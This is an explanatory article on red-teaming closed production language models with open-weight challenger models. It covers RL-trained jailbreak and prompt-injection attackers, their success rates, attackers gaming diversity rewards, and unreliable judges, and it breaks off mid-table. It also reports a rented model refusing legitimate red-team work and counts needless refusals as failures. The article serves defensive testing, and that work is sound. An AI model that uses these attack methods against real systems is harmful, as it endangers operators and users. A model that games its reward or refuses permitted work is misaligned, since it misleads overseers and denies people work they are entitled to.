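# Using an open model to red-team a closed production model: how it works and whether it finds real failures

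## What an open challenger model is and why one would be kept

Red teaming with an open challenger tests an AI system already in public use by using a second, separately trained model to look for its failures. Suppose a company's customer-service assistant runs on a commercial language model. The company also keeps a smaller model, downloaded from the internet, on its own computers. The smaller model writes test inputs such as awkward requests, trick questions and documents containing misleading instructions. The commercial model responds to them, a judge scores each answer as acceptable or as a failure, and staff investigate the failures. The company repeats the test whenever either model changes, for as long as the assistant stays in service.

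The smaller model in this pairing is an open-weight model. A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns one text into another. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a product or a programming interface. The production system is the closed model as deployed, with its operator's instructions, the tools it can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring around it. Testers have to know whether they are testing the bare model or the production system, because a filter may stop an answer that the bare model would have given, and a tool that reads email opens a route for attack that the bare model does not have.

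A red team plays the adversary to find weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. In red-teaming for language models, the target is the model or system under test, and the attacker is a model that writes inputs meant to make the target fail. A checker answers or assesses the same question as the target, so that a disagreement exposes a possible error. The judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the target failed. A challenger is a separately trained open-weight model that an organisation keeps as an attacker or checker.

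Nobody has published a trial of the whole arrangement, in which an independent open model runs for months against a production system while people confirm and fix the failures it finds. The evidence comes from studies of its parts. Researchers have measured how often separately trained models make the same mistakes, tested many attackers against many targets, run open models trained as attackers against commercial models, and planted flaws in models to see whether auditors could find them. Some organisations have also described red teams that run continuously.

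### Attack and comparison

An attacker can be useful even if almost none of its inputs work. If one input in a thousand exposes a serious failure, the other 999 waste only time and money. A checker has to answer well itself, because its mistakes raise false alarms when the target is right, and it misses any mistake that both models make in the same way.

The inputs also differ, because an attacker invents them while a checker can work through questions that real users ask. If a customer asks to return an opened item after 30 days and the assistant agrees, the checker, given the same returns policy, might answer that the customer is too late. A person then reads the policy to see whether one or both models were wrong. This comparison gives an idea of what ordinary users are already getting, whereas an attack gives an idea of what a determined adversary could get the system to produce.

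Either can be done once, before launch. But a single test covers only one version of the system and the inputs the testers happened to try. Afterwards the developer may update the model behind the interface, the operator may rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool, and outsiders may discover new attacks. A standing challenger repeats the old tests after each change, including every input that once caused a failure, so that a repaired fault shows up if it returns. It also keeps searching for new faults. The drawback is a constant flow of reports, which somebody must read and somebody must have the authority to act on.

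### The challenger model in banking

The word "challenger" comes from lending. *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, a page from the US credit-scoring company FICO, describes how a lender tries a new strategy beside the established one, the champion, and promotes the new one if it does better. FICO's system for this dates from the mid-1980s. The software company Pega recommends a cautious variant, "shadow mode", in *Challenging a predictive model*. The challenger receives the same production data as the model in use, but its results don't affect any decision. An open model that checks a chatbot could run beside it in the same way.

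Bank supervisors had another reason to want a second model. A lender cannot tell whether a prediction of default was right until the borrower has had time to default. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) explains that benchmarking, which means comparing a model's output with an alternative source or method, gives an earlier indication of performance than waiting for the outcomes.

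Four years later two other regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), built a general doctrine around this kind of checking. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) rests on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge requires competence, incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the model's developers, and influence, without which nobody acts on the findings. Influence is easy to forget in a technical design. An open challenger could find hundreds of real failures and still achieve nothing if the team running it had no say over the production system.

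The regulators also said that a bank should investigate a disagreement between its main model and the benchmark, but should not assume that the main model is wrong, because the benchmark is only an alternative prediction and may differ through its data or methods. They counted agreement in the main model's favour, but warned that it could give "a false degree of comfort". Both cautions apply at least as strongly to a pair of language models.

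In a 2021 handbook for its examiners, the OCC called this sort of benchmark a "challenger model". Developers typically build one alongside the main model, and validators may build one later to track performance over time. The bank monitors both models to find weaknesses in the one in production, and can switch to the challenger temporarily while it resolves a problem.

The 2011 and 2021 documents are no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April, replaced the 2011 text. The OCC withdrew its handbook the same day in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The revised guidance keeps effective challenge, now defined by expertise, independence and standing within the organisation. It sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well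 as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Later in the year the OCC (2026) gave examiners a separate framework for such systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework's sixteen components include testing and independent challenge, and the OCC suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more damage. Banking therefore offers a precedent for a standing challenger, but the revised guidance does not require a bank to keep one to test a chatbot.

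The credit-scoring precedent is also only a partial match for red-teaming a chatbot. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, and that shows which credit model was right. A chatbot's answer may never have an outcome to check it against, so a judge has to assess it instead. A credit challenger also scores only the people who apply, whereas a red-teaming model generates inputs designed to make the champion fail.

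### Language models that test language models

The attacking half of the arrangement took a recognisable form in 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write test inputs in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Earlier testers had relied on people to write inputs by hand, which was expensive and limited the number and variety of tests. In the 2022 method, an attacker generates a test input *x*, the target produces a reply *y*, and a classifier *r*(*x*, *y*) predicts whether the reply is harmful. The method needs only the target's replies, so testers can use it on a closed model.

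The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. With no successful attacks to imitate, the attacker wrote half a million different questions to open conversations. The chatbot replied once to each, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that drew offensive replies and penalizing the attacker for drifting from its original behavior. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. Counting only failures would have made this attacker look like the best one tested, even though it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

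A stronger penalty produced an attacker whose questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. But the people and the models asked different kinds of questions. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker, and some innocent questions still drew offensive replies. By varying the tests, Perez and colleagues also found that the chatbot repeated private training data and gave out real telephone numbers as its own contact details.

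The attacker, target and classifier in the experiment were not independent. The attacker and target were both Gopher, the target with a set of instructions added, and the classifier was a smaller Gopher that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive remarks. The experiment is good evidence that one language model can find thousands of failures in another, but it could not show whether a separately trained attacker would find different failures, or more of them.

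### Reasons for an open challenger, and doubts

DeepMind's researchers could retrain their attacker because they had its weights. A company that rents a commercial model as its attacker has much less freedom, and the model may refuse to write attacks because developers train their products to decline such requests. With an open model, the company can change this behaviour itself, using methods ranging from a few examples in the prompt to full reinforcement learning.

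Owning a copy of the weights also fixes the challenger's version. If the failure count doubles overnight while the challenger and the judge have stayed the same, and there are enough tests to rule out chance, the production system has probably changed. With a rented challenger, the challenger itself might have changed instead. A small open model can also write tests in bulk cheaply on modest hardware, though the target's developer still charges for every reply and human reviewers still have to be paid. A checker that runs in-house can read real customer conversations without sending them to another company.

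An open challenger also lets the buyer of a closed language model gather evidence independently of the model's developer. Banks that buy scoring models face a similar problem. The FDIC noted that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or code, and it told examiners to look closely at banks that trusted a product merely because others in the industry accepted it. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC called a model's developer an important source of information, but not one that a bank could treat as objective or rely on alone.

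However, the open model will often be weaker than its target. This is a serious handicap for a checker, since many of its disagreements with the target will be its own mistakes. It may matter less for an attacker, because asking a question that trips a model up can be easier than answering it well, and Perez and colleagues found that smaller attackers than their main one also worked. But their target was a 2022 chatbot with little protection beyond its written instructions. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. A small challenger that does well against a poorly defended target may therefore do badly against a large, carefully trained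 one.

A second doubt is that two companies can train their models separately but on much of the same internet text, so that both models learn the same falsehood. For a similar reason, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider the risk from all their models together, including risk from common data, assumptions and methods. How much shared training data undermines a challenger depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two models fail on the same input than they would if their failures were independent.

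The judge can also be wrong. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may produce many false alarms, in which case people or other classifiers should confirm what it flags. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies would produce nearly 10,000 false reports in a run of half a million tests. Perez and colleagues thought it worse that a classifier may miss whole types of failure.

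### Kinds of failure

The word "failure" covers several different things, and a challenger that is good at finding one may be useless for finding another. Harmful compliance occurs when the target gives help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as practical assistance with a serious crime. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. Prompt injection occurs when the target reads text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, and follows instructions in it that neither the user nor the developer gave. Finding either kind of failure is mainly a job for a challenger that acts as an attacker.

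A checker is better suited to finding factual errors, at least where someone can look up the right answer afterwards. It is harder to say which kind of tester suits unwanted behaviour in ordinary use, such as insults, leaked personal data, flattery of a user's bad idea, or an assistant deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. This behaviour can occur without an adversary, so a tester who thinks only of attacks may never try the everyday request that triggers it.

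Needless refusal is the opposite of harmful compliance. For example, a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a common drug and the assistant declines to answer. Testers have to count these refusals too, because a target that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test but be useless.

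## How an open model is made into a standing attacker

A newly downloaded open-weight model is a general assistant. To turn it into a standing attacker, an organisation writes software that runs it in a loop, and may also train it further.

### The attack cycle

Each pass through the loop begins with a goal in ordinary language, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. The attacker turns the goal into an input, which might be a single question, a long conversation or, for prompt injection, a passage planted in a document that the target will read. The software sends this input to the target, and a judge scores the reply against the goal. The software then either gives the score to the attacker as feedback for its next attempt or uses it to update the attacker's parameters. If the attack worked, the software stores it with the goal, the reply, the score and the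 version of the target.

Whenever the production system changes, the organisation runs every stored attack against the new version. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. Each attack therefore needs several runs before the organisation considers the fault repaired.

Passing every stored test is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant than earlier versions. The benchmark's standard prewritten attack never worked on it. But a 4-billion-parameter open model they had trained to attack version 1.2 succeeded in 73.9% of the test cases within ten attempts, without further training.

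### Three levels of attacker

The simplest attacker is a prompted model. The tester describes the goal, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks for attacks. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

A more elaborate attacker works as an agent that reads the target's replies and the judge's scores, then revises its attempt. PAIR, one such method, rewrites an attack over several rounds, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weakest. The agent's parameters don't change, so it keeps what it learns about the target only in its notes.

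Reinforcement learning changes the open model's parameters. The attacker makes thousands of attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This takes more compute at the start, but the attacker carries what it has learned into each new test.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all three against four targets, using harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Every attacker was a version of the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the target failed at least once.

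| Target | Prompted, 1 attempt | Prompted, 120 attempts | Revising (PAIR), 120 attempts | Trained, 1 attempt | Trained, 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 49.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 64.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.0 | 49.0 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 58.5 |

With 120 attempts, the trained attacker did best on every target. But the number of attempts mattered more than the training, since the prompted model with 120 attempts easily beat the trained one with a single attempt. Every attempt against a closed model costs money, so the query budget may matter as much as the choice of attacker.

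Revision did surprisingly badly. On GPT-4.1 mini, the only closed model of the four, it succeeded on 11% of requests, while 120 independent attempts succeeded on 49%. Hu and colleagues note that an attacker with fixed parameters can gain from feedback only what it can extract from a growing set of notes. A model with 7 billion parameters may extract very little, and a stronger one might do better. Their method, Red-TTT, continually updates the attacker's parameters during the test and raised average success at 120 attempts from 55.9% to 72.4%.

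### The reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number to increase. For an attacker, that number is the score it can expect on an average attempt:

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*g*, *y*)]

Here π is the attacker, *g* is a goal from the training list, *y* is the target's reply to an input that π wrote for that goal, and *r* is the judge's score. E is the average over the goals and the inputs the attacker might write. If *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as it is for Yin and colleagues, then *J* is the attack success rate with one attempt per goal.

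Nobody can compute this average exactly, so training estimates it from samples. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes a group of inputs for the same goal. Each input's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 inputs succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, each success has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the wording of the successes and less likely to produce the wording of the failures.

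If all 16 inputs in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. Yin and colleagues give the probability that a group of *K* inputs contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*, where *s* is the chance that a single input succeeds. If *s* is one in a thousand and *K* is 16, more than 98% of groups are useless for training.

A small open model can have serious trouble learning to attack a strong closed one. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, its success rate stayed at zero. They instead trained it on easier targets first and moved it to a harder one only when it could already beat that target occasionally.

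### NVIDIA's pipeline

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes in full how to train an open model as an attacker. The team wanted a model that could attack toward any goal described in a sentence, including goals that it had never practised and that had no ready-made judge during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. It had already gone through ordinary safety training, but this did not prevent it from learning to attack.

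The goals came from garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The goals held out for testing mostly concerned code, and included writing malware and importing software packages that do not exist. (Criminals can exploit that second mistake by publishing a harmful package under the invented name.)

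For each goal, a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote a list of specific examples and a list of ways to disguise the request. It also wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions, where a "yes" meant the target had failed. The researchers combined the examples with the disguises to make 36,220 training prompts for the attacker.

During training, the attacker wrote five attacks for each prompt, the target replied, and a judge model applied the rubric. The reward had three levels:

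- 1 for an attack that succeeded
- 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed
- −0.2 for output so badly formatted that the software could not find an attack in it

An attacker that succeeds 30% of the time and garbles 10% of its outputs has an expected reward of 0.28. One pass through the training prompts took about 15 hours on two machines with eight H100 chips each, and the best attacker was trained for three passes.

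That attacker had trained against Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model that also judged its own replies. On the training goals, 85% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 33.89% for Qwen3-8B before training. On the held-out goals, its success rate was 29.35%, compared with 20.87% before training. Another attacker, trained against a copy of Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, so the target that gave the best results on the training goals did not give the best results on the held-out ones.

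The results on the held-out goals are more informative than those on the training goals. The final test on the training goals used the same kind of rubric that had supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from learning what scores well on such a rubric. For the held-out goals, Padmakumar and colleagues used garak's own detectors, which mostly search the reply for fixed patterns and played no part in training. The gain measured by these detectors was between 8 and 17 percentage points.

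Success varied widely around these averages, depending on the goal. On some held-out goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attackers succeeded, because the generated prompts had drifted from the original goal. In one case, the detector searched for an image link that could leak personal data, but the prompts did not make clear that the reply had to contain an image. On other held-out goals, success peaked before the third pass, a sign that the attacker was becoming too specialised in its training goals.

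An earlier version of the pipeline used the detectors to reward the attacker. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask for vaguely described scripts. The researchers saw little of this once they switched to many goals and generated rubrics. A detector can also miss real successes.

The experiment shows that a modest amount of computing can make a small model much better at attacking other open models. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the experiment did not test any commercial model, with or without filters and monitoring.

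### Why the attacker needs open weights

To train an attacker this way, the organisation needs to read the attacking model's token probabilities and change the parameters that produce them, which a text interface doesn't allow. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model writes in. At each update, the training software compares the probability of every token in an attack before and after the change. It may also compare these probabilities with the original model's, to keep the attacker's text from becoming nonsense.

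Many researchers leave the model's own parameters unchanged and train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside them. An organisation can keep several adapters for one model, perhaps one for jailbreaks and another for prompt injection, and switch between them. Saving an adapter also lets it run exactly the same attacker against later versions of the target.

A rented closed model may also refuse to attack at all. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an AI agent that their security company, Dreadnode, built to plan and run red-teaming tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work because the underlying model classified the operator's objective as harmful. The team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the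 Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives an idea of how much models can differ in willingness. In September, the writers' company, Scale AI, gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks. A reply counted as a violation if another model judged it offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%.

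These figures measure willingness to help attack a computer system, which is only a rough guide to how well a model would attack another model. They also come from one subject and from single requests with no follow-up. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why testers use open models for this work.

The same willingness makes such a challenger a poor standard for judging refusals. If an organisation used Scale's leading open model to check one of the two best closed models, and flagged every request that one answered and the other refused, Scale's test set would yield roughly 800 cases in which the challenger wrongly answered a request that the production model correctly refused. A reviewer who took the challenger's answers as normal might even conclude that the production model refused too much.

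Oathout and colleagues count needless refusals as failures and test for them against written rules. They write a request on one topic in four versions of increasing risk, and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. An organisation with a willing challenger needs rules like these because it cannot derive them from the challenger's behaviour.

### Collapse onto one style of attack

An attacker rewarded only for successful attacks tends to settle on one method. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when most of their attacker's questions ended up containing the same word. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked the process over three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was being trained at the same time to resist the attacks.

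By the end of training in Tava, the attackers' first attempts succeeded on 58% to 85% of the test goals, up from 4% or less, but the attacks had lost 37% to 39% of their original variety. Tava measured variety as the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same goal, which a separate text-comparison model estimated. One style grew from 14% of the successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

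Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) repeated the training with a target that never changed and found that the attacks narrowed even sooner, so the narrowing can happen without the target learning to resist the attacker's other methods. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the fixed target kept about half of its original variety, compared with 89% when the target was learning too. After 24 updates, both attackers had lost nearly half.

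The reward is a more likely cause. From the first update onward, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so training that reinforced them also made later attacks more alike. By the last few updates in these two runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker had largely stopped exploring weaknesses that still existed. Tava ran each condition only once, and part of the measured decline came from the attacks growing longer, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

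A narrow attacker is also less useful for repairs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing methods for training prompt-injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against one small open model, PISmith found at least one working attack for 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the other. PISmith's larger set of attacks gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons.

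To discourage an attacker from repeating one method, researchers can reward variety as well as success, but the attacker can often earn that reward without finding anything new. Attackers trained with RL-Hammer earned a reward for different text by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. He et al. therefore reward differences in method. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of recurring methods. The attacker earns extra reward when an attack succeeds in a way the dictionary does not already cover. The software rebuilds the dictionary during training, since otherwise the attacker could find one new method and keep earning the extra reward by repeating it.

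To check the result, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attacker reached about 0.60 on one model and 0.77 on another, while RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35. A language model did the grading, so these scores are less precise than they look.

Rewarding an attacker for diversity can also destabilize its training. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded theirs for producing attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on the held-out goals. In another, the training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

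Another remedy is to train against several targets, so that a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B alone succeeded 90.94% of the time on that model but averaged 42.05% on others. Attackers trained against better-defended models transferred more successfully. Training against several targets may still produce a single style of attack, because one style may work on all of them. An organisation could also save the attackers produced by several training runs. In Tava's three original runs, the most common style made up 79% of the final successes in one run and 32% in another.

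### Tools for running the cycle

An organisation can use existing tools instead of writing all this software itself. Garak, which supplied NVIDIA's training goals, is also a scanner that runs from the command line. Its probes send many kinds of test input, and its detectors examine the replies. Another tool, Promptfoo, reads its tests from configuration files, which makes a run easy to repeat.

Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT is closer to the full cycle. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists PyRIT's five parts as targets, datasets, a scoring engine, attack strategies and memory. The memory can hold the record of past attempts that a standing attacker needs.

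PyRIT includes more than 53 datasets of test inputs and more than 70 converters, which transform an input before the software sends it, according to *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post by Microsoft employee vsriramdas (2026). The post cautions that PyRIT supplies building blocks, not a finished pipeline, and shows how to add a release gate, a check that a new version must pass before it ships. Microsoft also offers a more automated service, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, based on PyRIT's attack strategies. Its documentation recommends scheduled runs after a system is deployed.

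With most of these tools, a person still has to choose and set up the attacks. Dreadnode's agent does this for the operator, who describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods and 130 scoring methods, runs the tests and writes up the results. Dheekonda and colleagues tried it on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. One operator, working toward 68 goals, ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded.

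Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the success rate is a poor guide to how the agent would perform against a current commercial model. The team has not formally compared the agent with expert human testers, who in Dheekonda's view are still better at long, subtle attacks and at new kinds of target. The agent's speed is easier to believe, and it makes reviewing the results the bottleneck. At that success rate, three hours of testing produces more than 500 apparent failures, and Help Net Security points out that someone must then work out which are real risks and which are scoring errors.

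## What counts as a real failure

The 500 or so apparent failures that Dreadnode's agent found in three hours could include 400 real ones or 40. For anyone responsible for a production system, a failure is real if it meets five conditions:

- It recurs when the tester repeats the input.
- It breaks a written policy or causes an actual error.
- The reply is harmful or wrong in substance, and doesn't just sound that way.
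- It happens in the production system as well as in the bare model.
- A plausible user or attacker could have supplied the input.

Developers that pay outsiders to report faults set similar terms. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March. Someone who reports that planted text can hijack a user's agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. For harmful agent actions that OpenAI has not listed, the reporter must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks don't qualify if they only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

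### Repeating the test

The target and the judge are both partly random, so an apparent failure may not recur, either because the target's reply was unusual or because the judge's verdict was. A tester can distinguish these cases by grading the saved reply several more times, then sending the input to the target again.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that the judge alone can change the results substantially. They ran four published attack methods against five open models and had Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, grade the replies. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so the target had not caused it. They used only ten prompts, so the exact figures are rough. A judge without randomness can also still be wrong,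 and it will repeat the same wrong verdict every time.

A failure can be real even if it rarely recurs. An input that triggers a failure one time in ten has about a 35% chance of not triggering it in ten repeats, but an adversary can keep sending the input until it does. OpenAI's 50% rule makes sense for deciding which reports to pay for. A team testing its own system would do better to record how often each failure recurs and estimate how often users will send similar inputs.

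### Broken rules and empty answers

Sometimes the target does what the tester asked, but no rule forbade it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests had "succeeded" without any attack. One of these requests asked how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. The researchers judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with the other seven borderline.

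Reinforcement learning makes this worse because an attacker can easily earn the reward with borderline requests, such as the requests for vague scripts that NVIDIA's early attacker made. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the forbidden behaviour before the test, then checking that each request would produce it.

A reply can also give no help without refusing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the replies in three ways. The crudest judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, using StrongREJECT, a published guide for scoring whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. When the attack translated the request into a less common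 language, the success rate was 96.0% by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers inspected only translated the request back into English.

Even a detailed answer from a jailbroken model may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke them and marked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Stronger models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an answer from a strong production model is useless just because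 a jailbreak produced it.

For code, a program can do part of the checking. *Breaking the Code* (2025) uses a judge to identify harmful code, then checks whether that code compiles and whether it runs in an isolated environment. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes grading other answers for accuracy and substance against a reference answer. However, someone has to supply the reference, and a language model will often refuse to write one for a harmful question.

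### Filters and access

An attack that works on a model without filters may still fail to get a harmful reply to a user when filters are in place. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attack methods on models with filters. It counted an attack as successful only if the input got past the filter, the model gave a harmful reply, and the reply also got past the filter. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. One attack worked on 99% of requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model, without filters, but on average only 4% of its attempts went undetected by a filter.

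Filters don't always help much. According to VentureBeat, the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 includes prompt injection results for the model operating a computer through its graphical interface. Attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. Testing only the bare model would have overstated the risk, but assuming that the safeguards would catch everything would have been a much larger error.

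Other apparent failures depend on access that no outsider has. Test software may let the challenger write into the operator's instructions or make up earlier replies by the assistant. A realistic test of prompt injection puts the hostile text only where a stranger could put it, such as in an email, a web page or an uploaded file. Access also varies between products. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some jailbreaks change the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. A programmer who pays for direct access to the model may be able to change those settings, but a shopper using a store's chatbot can't, so the failure could be real for one product and irrelevant to the other.

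### Duplicates

Fifty inputs that exploit the same weakness count as one finding. This matters a lot with trained attackers, which tend to settle on one style of attack. One practical rule is to group inputs as one failure if a single fix would stop them all, and to keep the extra inputs for testing the fix.

The goals may overlap as well. Xin and colleagues combined five public sets of test requests and removed those with similar meanings, which left 417. For repeated attempts at the same goal, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the target gave a new reply almost every time, while a low result means most replies were repeats. This catches exact repeats, but a hundred differently worded replies could still come from one weakness.

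### Model judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that a judge model trained for StrongREJECT scoring had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful, including when the content was inaccurate.

Four other judges then graded a sample of 2,746 replies that the first judge had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average they did only slightly better than guessing, so they were almost no help in rechecking another judge's flags. This doesn't mean they are wrong half the time in ordinary use, because the sample left out every reply that the first judge had passed, and most of those were plain refusals that are easy to grade. All four judges date from 2024, so newer models may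 do better.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports far better results from six judging methods, most of them running on a recent Qwen model. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set of 400 and 95.2% in another set of 330. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless replies in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set contained no refusals, and only 73 of its replies were real failures, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench method, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of this set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were harmless. Each set came from a team that had also designed one of the six methods, but JADES did best on both.

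Some false alarms are refusals that the judge mistakes for harmful replies. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a check in which people who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 500 replies from models that process audio. Compared with their labels, the judge had raised 43 false alarms and missed three harmful replies. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. With a judge like this, a target would score worse for explaining its refusals.

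Style can also hide failures. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different reply style could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. An update to the production model may change how it writes, so a standing challenger's failure count could rise or fall with no change in safety. Someone should therefore check a fresh sample of the judge's verdicts after each update.

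### When real failures are rare

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms if real failures are rare enough. Suppose a challenger makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 cause true failures. The judge catches 95% of the true failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies:

- True failures flagged: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

The judge reports about 247 failures, of which about 19% are real. The apparent failure rate is 2.5%, five times the true rate of 0.5%. A 2% false-alarm rate is lower than any that Mu measured, though Mu's sets had more hard cases.

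A second check of the 247 reports can help a lot or not at all, depending on who or what does it. The table compares four possibilities.

| Check on the flagged replies | True failures kept | False alarms kept | Share real |
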